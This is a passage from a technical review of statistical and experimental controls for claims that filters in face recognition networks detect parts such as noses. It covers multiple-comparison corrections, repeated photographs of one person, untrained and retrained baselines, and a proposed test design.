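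The maximum-score null limits the chance of even one false label. A study that counts the part filters in a layer can usually tolerate a few false labels, so the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported labels that are false, suits it better. At a cut-off of 0.001, chance would produce about 19 hits among 19,456 unrelated pairs, so if 200 pairs passed, roughly 10% of them would probably be false. At a cut-off of 0.05, chance would produce about 973 hits, so if 1,200 pairs passed, about 81% could be false.

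The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure chooses the cut-off automatically. It ranks all *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *k* at which

*p*ₖ ≤ *kq* / *m*,

where *q* is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. It then reports the first *k* pairs. With *q* at 10%, the 200th smallest p-value would have to be no higher than about 0.001. The standard version assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, and a stricter version covers other cases.

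The false discovery rate describes the list of labels as a whole. In a list of 200 labels with a 10% rate, about 20 are false, and the procedure doesn't identify which ones. A researcher who wants to label a particular filter a nose detector needs stronger evidence about that filter.

Retesting a filter's best-scoring label on new photographs can provide strong enough evidence. The best of 38 scores is high partly through luck, which doesn't carry over to new data. For an unrelated filter with independent labels, the best score averages about 2.1 standard deviations above chance on the first set of faces, but the same label averages chance level on the second. A researcher who fixes the label in advance makes only one comparison on the new faces, so the ordinary 5% level applies. Testing one label for each of 512 unrelated filters would still produce about 26 false hits, so a survey of the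 layer needs a correction for multiple comparisons at this stage too.

### Many photographs of the same person

The new faces should belong to new people. Photographs of one person show the same nose, and usually the same skin tone and similar hair, so a filter tends to respond to them similarly. Ten photographs of one man with a hooked nose provide much less evidence that a filter detects hooked noses than photographs of ten men with hooked noses.

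A standard formula from survey research estimates how much less. If *n* photographs include *m* of each person, the effective number of independent photographs is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between a filter's responses to two photographs of the same person. The bottom line is called the design effect. Suppose the 256 photographs that activate a unit most strongly come from 41 people, or 6.24 photographs each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 5.24 × 0.5, or 3.62, and the 256 photographs are worth about 71 independent ones. A result that seemed to be 3 standard errors above chance would really be about 1.6 above it.

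The assumed correlation of 0.5 is plausible. Parde and colleagues' figures for template entries imply a correlation of about 0.6, after subtracting the share that random groups of photographs would produce. Convolutional filters may have a lower correlation, because many respond to details such as expression and lighting.

The problem is worse when some people have many more photographs than others. In Rot and colleagues' study, 92 of the 256 photographs for the bindi feature show the same person. If the other 164 were spread evenly over 40 people, the value of *m* in the formula would be the average weighted by group size, Σ*mᵢ*² / Σ*mᵢ* = 35.7, where *mᵢ* is the number of photographs of person *i*. The design effect would rise to 18.3, and the 256 photographs would give only as much information as 14 independent ones.

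The researcher can avoid much of this loss by first averaging the responses for each person and then averaging the 41 results. This raises the effective number from 14 to about 66, because the person with 92 photographs no longer dominates the average. SCOUT avoids the problem in its final check by using at most one photograph per person.

Permutation tests should also account for having several photographs of the same person. If a label describes the person, such as a hooked nose, the test should shuffle labels between people and give all of a person's photographs the same label. If the label can vary between photographs of the same person, as glasses can, shuffling within each person removes the effect of identity. A test that shuffles labels freely across all 256 photographs treats them as independent, so it can produce very small p-values from a few people's faces.

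### How far a label can be trusted

Recent work puts limits on the error in a filter's label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the score measured on a sample of images with the score the same unit would get on an unlimited supply of similar images. For accuracy, which is the share of images on which the unit's activity and the label agree, their bound is

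*r* = √( ln(2*C* / δ) / (2*n*) ),

where *n* is the number of independent images, *C* is the number of candidate labels and δ is the accepted chance of error. With probability 1 − δ, every label's measured score is within *r* of its true score.

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.014 for one label, 0.019 for 38 labels and 0.026 for 19,456 pairs. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of labels or pairs. The label with the highest measured score has a true score within twice the margin of the highest true score of any label.

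For intersection over union, *n* counts only the images where the unit is active or the label applies. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, 7% of images met this condition and the true score was 0.43. With 10,000 images and 38 labels, *n* would be 700 and the margin about 0.07. This margin is small enough to support a score of 0.43, but a score of 0.05 could come from a unit whose true score is zero. Network Dissection counts pixels, which would make *n* look very large, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

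Yan and colleagues also measured how much a label depends on the choice of images. They drew 100 new sets at random from the original images, allowing repeats, and relabelled each neuron on every set. With Network Dissection, a neuron's most frequent label appeared on average in 79% of the sets for a ResNet-50, 91% for a vision transformer and only 28% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. For ConvNeXt, it took about seven labels per neuron to cover 90% of the sets. A single run on ConvNeXt would give one label per neuron without showing the alternatives.

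One proposal is to report a set of labels that covers most of the reruns, along with a minimum probability that the set includes the right label. The calculation assumes that the right label is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin. It also treats the reruns as independent trials, although they all reuse the same original images, so the stated minimum is probably too high.

A face study could use the same procedure but should randomly sample people rather than photographs. A label that persists across reruns is stable but can still be wrong. For example, a filter that responds to the middle of an aligned crop, rather than to the nose itself, could be labelled "nose" in all 100 reruns.

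### Scores that reward the wrong label

A high score can be reliable and still favour a label that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this fault, drawing on 19 earlier studies. They showed that most methods for judging labels list a unit's response to every image, list how well the label fits every image, and calculate a score from the two lists. The methods differ in the score, the source of the labels, the images used, and whether they compare whole images or smaller pieces such as pixels.

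One example is a neuron that is active for pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that are active | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

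Of the three measures, only intersection over union gives "pet" alone the highest score. The share of active images that fit the label can't separate "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and the share of fitting images that are active can't separate it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

The names of the two shares are easy to confuse because papers use them in opposite ways. Oikarinen and two colleagues call the share of active images that fit the label "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Researchers who treat the neuron as a detector of the label call the same share "precision". Oikarinen and the same two colleagues swap the two terms in their paper on guarantees.

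Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. The missing-labels test removes the correct label from a random half of the images that have it, making the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, making it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. They counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, using real units from vision and language models and simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests.

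Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and AUPRC. The F1 score combines the two shares in the pet example into one number. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises both across all possible cut-offs. The table shows how often selected scores fell for real units. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons whose meaning was already known. It shows how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect.

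| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Ranking of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Share of active images that fit | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Share of fitting images that are active | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
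| Area under the ROC curve | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Most failures occurred with rare features. Suppose 10 of 10,000 faces have hooked noses and a filter is active for exactly those 10. Wrongly labelling 10 more faces as hooked lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.999, which is too small a change to count, but it halves the intersection over union, from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy hardly changes because most of it comes from the thousands of faces that have straight noses and leave the filter inactive.

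Many studies judge a unit by the images that activate it most strongly, which amounts to measuring the share of active images that fit the label. That score never fell in the extra-labels test, because labels added to inactive images don't affect it. Mixing in some random images helped only a little. When half the sample came from the top 0.2% of responses, even correlation failed.

The fault is especially serious for faces. Nearly every face photograph contains a nose, so the photographs that activate any filter most strongly do too, and a panel of judges could truthfully confirm "nose" for all 512 filters. Using correlation doesn't solve the problem, because it is undefined when every image has the same label. The researcher needs either images without noses or a label that applies to only some noses.

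Passing both tests is a minimum requirement for a metric. Cosine similarity passed, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that it depends heavily on a unit's average response. Intersection over union also passed, but on aligned crops it can give a high score to a filter just for being active where the feature usually appears. The researchers added or removed labels at random, whereas the errors that matter most for faces are systematic, such as confusing a nose with its usual position.

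### Comparing with an untrained network

Researchers shuffle the labels to estimate how a filter would score if its responses were unrelated to the facial part. This doesn't test whether the network learned the relationship through training, so they also compare the trained network with one of the same design whose weights are random.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found that random weights can produce a preference for faces. They filled AlexNet with random weights and showed it 200 images each of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other category (*p* < 0.001), without correcting for the number of units. An average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer qualified.

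Chance would produce at most about 43 units at that cut-off, so multiple comparisons don't explain this result. The selected units also responded more to faces in four new sets of images. Baek and colleagues suggest that faces have a simple and distinctive layout, which some random combinations of filters happen to detect. They also found units selective for 39 of 1,000 kinds of object.

The finding applies to whole faces, not to individual features such as noses, because the selected units responded no more to scrambled faces than to other objects. Each unit in this study is one cell of a feature map, and cells from the same filter often had different preferences, so the study doesn't show that any untrained filter detects faces at every position.

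Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, dispute the claim about untrained networks. They searched 20 untrained networks for units that responded selectively to faces, bodies or scenes, and required a *t* statistic above 7 against every other category. None of the 20 networks met this standard across the three categories, while trained networks reliably did. Some units in the untrained networks passed a looser cut-off of 3, but their selectivity didn't consistently carry over to new images.

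Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-offs. With 288 images in a category, a *t* of 7 requires the average responses to differ by about 0.58 standard deviations, and a *t* of 3 requires only 0.25. The cut-off Baek and colleagues used corresponds to roughly 0.33, closer to the looser one. With 100 times as many images, a difference of 0.06 would give a *t* of 7. A tiny p-value therefore doesn't mean that a unit is strongly selective, and studies should report the size of the difference too. The two studies also used different images, and their conclusions still differ on whether weak preferences in untrained networks are reliable.

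Counting selective units can also mislead. When Baek and colleagues trained the network on images that included faces as a category, it had fewer face-selective units than before, but those units were more selective for faces. From the counts alone, training would appear to have weakened the network's response to faces.

The same check applies to saliency maps, which are meant to mark the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of a simple edge detector.

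Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks had to memorise the training images and could only guess on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Khorrami and colleagues used the same method to visualise what their filters responded to, so the clear noses and mouths in those visualisations may partly reflect edges in the photographs. Their comparison of the filters with muscle-movement labels doesn't depend on the visualisations.

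*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests caution about this test. When images contained several objects and the task determined which one mattered, guided backpropagation marked the right object and its maps looked different in a random network. Its earlier failure may partly reflect the use of images that, like aligned face crops, have only one thing to highlight.

Sparse autoencoders have fared poorly in similar comparisons, so far mostly on language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with learned weights and on others with random weights. In many settings, automatic ratings of how interpretable the features were did not differ much between the two. Unlike features from the trained models, those from the random models tended to respond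 to one or a few specific words or word fragments at every depth, a difference the ratings did not capture.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. The partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of editing the model through its features, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. FaceMINT and SCOUT rely on the same kind of tool, so their named features would be more convincing if compared with results from a partly frozen autoencoder and an untrained face network.

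Comparison with an untrained network can rule out the claim that a score reflects learning. If random filters get as many "nose" labels as trained ones, the labels come from the images, the network's design or the scoring method. That result doesn't prove that the trained filters fail to detect noses, because a random filter could respond to noses by accident. A trained filter could also score higher than its random counterpart without detecting noses, because training on aligned crops can strengthen a filter's preference for the middle of the picture. Networks trained on the same faces with shuffled identities would be a closer comparison, because they process aligned faces throughout training but can't learn which features distinguish people in general.

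### Does the filter come back after retraining?

Testing whether face recognition training produces nose filters requires more than one network, because a single training run might produce one by luck. Researchers can repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, and look for a nose filter in each new network. A claim about one filter in one network doesn't require this repetition.

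In a test across networks, the number of networks limits how small the p-value can be, however many faces each one processes. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compares trained and untrained networks over five seeds with a permutation test. Each seed's difference can be positive or negative, which gives 32 possible patterns, so the p-value can't fall below 1/32, or 0.031, even if all five seeds agree. After correction for just two comparisons, no result could be significant at the 5% level.

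Filter 142 in one network has no connection with filter 142 in another. *Convergent Learning* (2015) therefore tests whether one network's units can be reordered to match another's one to one. A face study could show both networks the same photographs and pair the filters whose responses are most strongly correlated. This again selects a maximum, so unrelated filters can appear to match. With 100 independent photographs, the best of 512 unrelated filters would reach a correlation of about 0.30 by chance. With the equivalent of only 14 independent photographs, it would exceed 0.7.

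Studies disagree on how closely separately trained networks match. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) found that the same convolutional layers in networks with different starting weights were less alike than researchers generally expected. A review, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), cites several studies that found similarity even between single neurons, but also recent work showing that apparent agreement depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) describes neurons that recur across separately trained language models.

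Networks with the same accuracy may not have the same filters. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), 16 of 20 pairs of networks with different training histories matched in accuracy. The networks in these pairs still had measurably different internal representations and gave different answers on about 3% of examples. Two face recognition networks with the same error rate could likewise have different filters for the nose, or only one of them could have such a filter.

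Units in two networks can fail to match even when both networks hold the same features, because the networks may distribute those features differently. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) showed that if one network gives each feature its own unit and the other mixes three features equally in each unit, the best match between units has a correlation of only 1/√3, or 0.58. They then trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to store up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. When they compared units by how they combined the features both networks had learned, almost every unit's best match was below 0.5.

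When Longon and colleagues compared sparse features instead of units, agreement between networks rose sharply for those with 16 and 32 units. It fell for the smallest networks, probably because the two networks being compared had learned different features. If face networks trained from different seeds share a nose direction but no nose filter, that would support the view that the feature is spread over many units. If a nose filter also recurs across seeds and responds the same way to the noses of new people, luck in a single training run is a poor explanation for it.

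## A test design that could settle the question for one filter

Suppose a researcher notices that filter 87 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet is active over the nose in most photographs. To find out whether the filter detects noses, the researcher can combine the tests into one evaluation. The order matters because a researcher who has seen some results can adjust the claim, the pass marks or the choice of filter to fit them.

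### Stating the claim first

The researcher starts by writing down what "filter 87 detects noses" means and which results would count against it. A reasonable definition is that the filter's response follows the nose when it moves, falls sharply when the nose disappears, and falls much less when something else disappears. The claim that the network uses this response to recognise people needs a separate test.

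The claim also needs pass marks. Filter 87 might pass if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its peak follows the nose in at least 80% of faces, both when the whole face shifts and when only the nose moves.
- It keeps at least 80% of its response when the face shifts.
- Replacing the nose with skin lowers its response by at least half.
- That drop is more than three times the drop from the same edit to the mouth, an eye, a cheek or the forehead.

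The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but the researcher has to choose them before testing. *A Deep Learning Perspective on the Origin of Facial Expressions* (2017) reports that 50 of 256 filters in an emotion network were active, and that 43 of those matched a facial muscle movement. How impressive that is depends on how easily a filter could have failed to match.

The researcher should also check that the filter's strong responses are well above its average. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises methods that look only at a unit's strongest responses, because those may be close to its average and the unit may have no clear function. This check needs some images without noses, because a general nose detector tested only on faces would look like a filter that responds strongly to everything.

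### Choosing on some people, testing on others

Yan and colleagues describe labelling a unit as roughly the reverse of machine learning. The researcher searches for a label that fits a fixed unit, rather than training a network to fit fixed labels. A label can therefore overfit the photographs used to choose it, just as a network can overfit its training data. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend finding an explanation with one set of data and evaluating it with another. For faces, the two sets should also contain different people.

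The test's settings, such as patch size, can overfit too. Oikarinen and colleagues chose their settings using a random 5% of units and reported results for the other 95%. A face researcher could similarly tune the test on other filters and run it on filter 87 only after the settings are final.

### Running the tests

The researcher runs filter 87 on ordinary aligned crops, on crops shifted by 16 pixels, and on edited faces in which only the nose has moved. Zhang and Günther found misaligned cells in deeper networks, so a filter could peak in the "wrong" cell and still follow the nose. The researcher therefore records how far the peak moves rather than which cell it starts in.

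The researcher then replaces the nose with skin, and makes edits of the same size and shape to the mouth, an eye, a cheek and the forehead. For each person and each comparison region, the result is

margin = (drop for the nose) − 3 × (drop for the other region).

An average margin above zero means the nose matters more than three times as much as the other region. Unlike the selectivity index, the margin stays stable when both drops are tiny.

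The researcher compares these scores with three baselines. The first is an estimate of what chance would produce, made by randomly swapping the labels "nose" and "mouth" on each person's two drops thousands of times. The second is the score of an artificial filter that always peaks in filter 87's usual cell, which shows how a pure location filter would perform. The third comes from untrained copies of the network, which show what random weights can achieve. In each copy, the researcher picks the most promising filter on the first group of people and tests it on the second, because filter 87 was also chosen as the best of 512.

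To test whether the network uses filter 87, the researcher replaces the filter's feature map with its average map and recomputes the templates. The deletions by Parde and colleagues showed that overall accuracy is too insensitive a measure, so it's better to compare pairs of photographs that are identical except that one has another person's nose. If filter 87 carries information about noses, this replacement should make the two templates in each pair more alike.

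For comparison, the researcher deletes random filters whose activity has a similar average and varies by a similar amount to that of the tested filter. Without this matching, the tested filter could seem important only because the comparison filters were inactive. In the emotion network, where 50 of 256 filters were active, about four in five random choices would be inactive filters, and deleting them would change nothing.

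Finally, to find out whether training tends to produce such filters, the researcher retrains the network from perhaps ten random starts and looks for a matching filter each time.

### Three invented filters

Three invented versions of filter 87 show how the tests work together. In each version, the response in a cell is the sum of up to three amounts. The filter adds the first if the cell contains the nose, the second if the cell is where the nose falls in an aligned crop, and the third if the cell below contains the mouth.

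| Version | Nose in the cell | Usual nose cell | Mouth in the cell below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part detector | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Location filter | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mixed filter | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On an aligned face, all three filters peak at 1.0 over the nose. If the whole face shifts by one cell, the mixed filter gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 in the nose's new cell and 0.3 in the old one, so its peak moves with the face but drops to 0.7. If only the nose moves, the mixed filter gives 0.4 in the new cell and 0.6 in the old one, so its peak stays where it was.

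We assume that the visible join left by any edit lowers the response by a further 0.05. Replacing the nose with skin then leaves the mixed filter with 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.55, a drop of 0.45. The other figures for moving and editing are calculated the same way. The last three rows of the next table are plausible results that don't follow from the weights.

| Result | Part detector | Location filter | Mixed filter | Separates the detector from |
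|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak is on the nose in aligned crops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Peak follows a shifted face | Yes | No | Yes | Location filter |
| Response left after the shift | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Mixed filter |
| Peak follows the nose when only the nose moves | Yes | No | No | Both |
| Drop when skin replaces the nose | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Both |
| Drop when skin replaces the mouth | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Mixed filter |
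| Margin, nose against mouth | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.60 | Both |
| Margin, nose against forehead | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.30 | Location filter |
| Nose drop exceeds mouth drop by more than chance | Yes | No | Yes | Location filter |
| Margin against the mouth beats the best untrained filters | Yes | No | No | Both |
| Nose-swapped templates become more alike after deletion | By 6% | By 0% | By 2% | Location filter |
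| Retrained networks with a matching filter | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Mixed filter |

A researcher who stopped too soon would mistake the mixed filter for a nose detector. Its peak follows a shifted face, and with enough people its nose drop of 0.45 would be significantly larger than its mouth drop of 0.35. If similar filters lower the nose-swap difference by at most 1%, it also passes the deletion test, so the network does get some information about noses from it. It fails because it depends almost as much on the mouth as on the nose.

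The location filter could well recur in every retrained network, because every network would receive the same aligned crops and the same borders of zeros. Finding a filter again after retraining is therefore evidence about training rather than about what the filter detects.

Real filters would give noisier results. The detector might follow the nose in 90% of faces rather than all of them, and its response might depend on the shape of the nose. The pass marks allow for some of this variation.

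### How many people the test needs

The number of people limits the test more than the number of photographs. A standard formula gives the number of people needed as

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest average margin worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the margin between people. The value of *z*₁ depends on the accepted chance of passing a filter by mistake (1.64 for 5%), and *z*₂ on the wanted chance of passing a real detector (1.28 for 90%).

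Suppose each drop has a standard deviation of 0.15 and the two drops vary independently. The margin multiplies one drop by three, so its variance is 0.15² + (3 × 0.15)² = 0.225. If Δ is 0.15, the test needs (1.64 + 1.28)² × 0.225/0.0225, or 86 people. In practice, the researcher would estimate σ from the people used to choose the filter.

That is enough for one comparison region, but filter 87 has to pass the comparisons with all four. With a 90% chance of passing each, a real detector with the smallest margin would pass all four only 66% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Restoring the overall chance to 90% raises *z*₂ to 1.94 and the number of people needed to 129. Testing more filters slightly increases that number.

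| Filters tested on the new people | People needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 129 |
| 20 | 226 |
| 512 | 322 |

Extra photographs of each person help only a little. If two photographs of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, using ten of each person lowers the number of people needed from 129 to 71, but takes 710 photographs. No number of photographs per person would bring it below 65.

Rot and colleagues edited 16 photographs for each of four features. Under the assumptions above, a test with 16 people and one comparison region would reliably detect only margins of about 0.35 or more, which is enough for large effects like theirs but not for subtle ones. They also counted how many different people appeared in the 256 photographs that most strongly activated each of their 16 features, and found between 41 and 246 per feature. Other studies could easily report the same count.

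Testing a claim about one kind of nose requires a different sample. Yan and colleagues' error bound for the area under the ROC curve is tightest when half of the images have the feature. If only 1% have it, reaching the same precision takes about 25 times as many images. A researcher testing for hooked noses should therefore look for equal numbers of people with and without them.

### Checking that the test can find a detector

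If filter 87 fails the test, it may not be a nose detector, or the test may be unable to find one. Known positives, which are units already known to be detectors, help separate these explanations because they should pass a working test. Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons in the last layer of object classifiers as known positives, since training fixes which object each of these neurons stands for.

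The simplest known positive is a unit the researcher builds by hand. The researcher made the edits, so they know where the nose is in every image. The unit's map has a 1 in the nose's cell and 0 elsewhere, or 0 everywhere if the nose is missing, plus some random noise. Mixing this unit with a location filter shows how strict the test is. With the pass marks above and no noise, a unit that is 85% nose and 15% location passes, but one that is 75% nose fails because it keeps only 75% of its response when the face shifts.

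A researcher can use a hand-built unit to check the measurements, but not to check how the edits affect the network, because the unit's output isn't computed by the network. To check that, the researcher could train one extra filter on top of the frozen network to mark the nose, using labelled faces at many positions in the crop. If even this filter stops responding when an edit moves the nose by 16 pixels, the editing is probably the cause.

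The filters that Yin and colleagues trained to respond to regions of the face are also useful but less certain positives, because the training did not specify noses. More of these filters should pass than filters in the same network with ordinary training. The test should use skin patches because Yin and colleagues trained their networks on faces covered with black or noisy rectangles, and the filters may have adapted to those.

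#### The planted eyeglasses

A researcher can also plant a pattern in the training data and check whether the test finds it. Teotia and colleagues did this with eyeglasses. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify gender on six versions of a training set, in which *P*% of the men and (100 − *P*)% of the women wore glasses. Glasses gave no clue to gender when *P* was 50, while all the men and none of the women wore them when *P* was 100. The researchers then used Hierarchical Network Dissection to count the "eyeglasses" filters in the second-to-last convolutional layer.

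The number of eyeglasses filters more than tripled with full bias but barely changed with partial bias, so the count missed partial bias even though glasses can still be a strong clue to gender when the bias is partial. At a *P* of 90, a program that answered "man" for every face with glasses and "woman" for every other face would be right 90% of the time. The number of filters for the eye region rose with *P*, so the method could detect the change by region but not by feature.

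This experiment controlled the data but not the filters, so the true number of eyeglasses filters in each network is unknown. The partly biased networks may have learned few of them. But among the 50 photographs of men that produced the strongest responses, the number with glasses rose with *P*, which suggests that the networks were changing. Removing the glasses from test photographs and checking whether each network's answer changed would have shown how much it relied on them.

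Teotia and colleagues repeated the experiment with black-and-white photographs in place of glasses. This time, in all four layers they examined, clearly more filters favoured either colour or black and white with full bias than with none, and in one layer the number rose steadily with the bias. They used the part of their method that handles whole-image traits, which may be more sensitive. A method that detects one kind of pattern may miss another, so known positives for a nose test should be about as small as a nose.

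### A cheaper version

Few researchers would do all this for one filter out of 512. Retraining is the most demanding step, and an auditor of a commercial system may not have the training data. Teotia and colleagues had data to train their own recognition network but couldn't match FaceNet's accuracy, partly because their hardware couldn't handle large enough batches of images. Careful editing is also slow, which is why Rot and colleagues edited so few photographs for most features.

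Running the network on the images takes little effort by comparison. A smaller version of the test could keep the written pass marks, the separate groups of people, the shifted crops and the five skin patches, which a program can place using facial landmarks. With the original photograph, that makes seven images per person, or 903 for 129 people. The hand-built detector and the location filter add almost no work.

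This version would still separate the three invented filters, because the location filter fails when the face shifts and the mixed filter fails when skin replaces the mouth. The test would also reject a filter that responds to the space between the eyes and mouth whether or not it contains a nose. If a filter passed, its response would follow the face and depend mainly on the nose. But the researcher couldn't say whether training produced the filter or whether the network uses it to recognise people.

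### What published studies have checked

The table compares five studies of face networks against the full design. "Partly" means a study made a related check but left out something the design requires. Where a check is marked "Not reported", the researchers may still have tried it.

| Control | Sun and colleagues | Khorrami and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Teotia and colleagues | Rot and colleagues |
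|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people for choosing and testing | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shifted faces or moved parts | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | Not reported | Not reported |
| Edits to the part and to equal areas elsewhere | Partly | Not reported | Partly | Not reported | Partly |
| Shuffled labels | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly |
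| Location-only filter | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Untrained network | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Deletion, with similar filters for comparison | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | Not reported | Not reported |
| Retrained networks | Not reported | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | Partly |
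| Known positives | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Done | Not reported |

Sun and colleagues tested neurons on people who were absent from the network's training data and split the photographs into two halves, but they don't say whether the halves contained different people. They compared the neurons with guessing and with an older description of facial texture instead of shuffling labels. When they covered increasingly large areas of the face, the pattern of active neurons hardly changed until the covered area was large, but they didn't compare the effects of covering different facial parts.

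Yin and colleagues used turned heads rather than shifted faces. They covered five regions of the face but did not state that the regions were equal in area. They also searched for matching faces using only the template entries for one part, and did not try random entries.

Khorrami and colleagues found similar-looking filters in two networks trained on different collections of faces, but they checked whether the filters matched muscle-movement labels in only one of the networks, using training images.

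Rot and colleagues edited only the feature in question. They compared the photographs that activated a feature most with those that activated it least, instead of shuffling labels. An age classifier put 239 of the 256 photographs that most activated the "infants" feature in the 0–2 age group, and none of those that least activated it. They also found many of the same concepts in two networks with different designs and training data, which is weaker evidence than finding the same feature after retraining one design.

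Three of the five studies examined convolutional filters. Sun and colleagues and Rot and colleagues examined the template, for which a location-only filter is a less natural comparison. The three filter studies did not include comparisons with a location-only filter or an untrained network. These would have been among the easiest comparisons to add, since a location-only filter needs only an artificial map and an untrained network needs only a new set of random weights.
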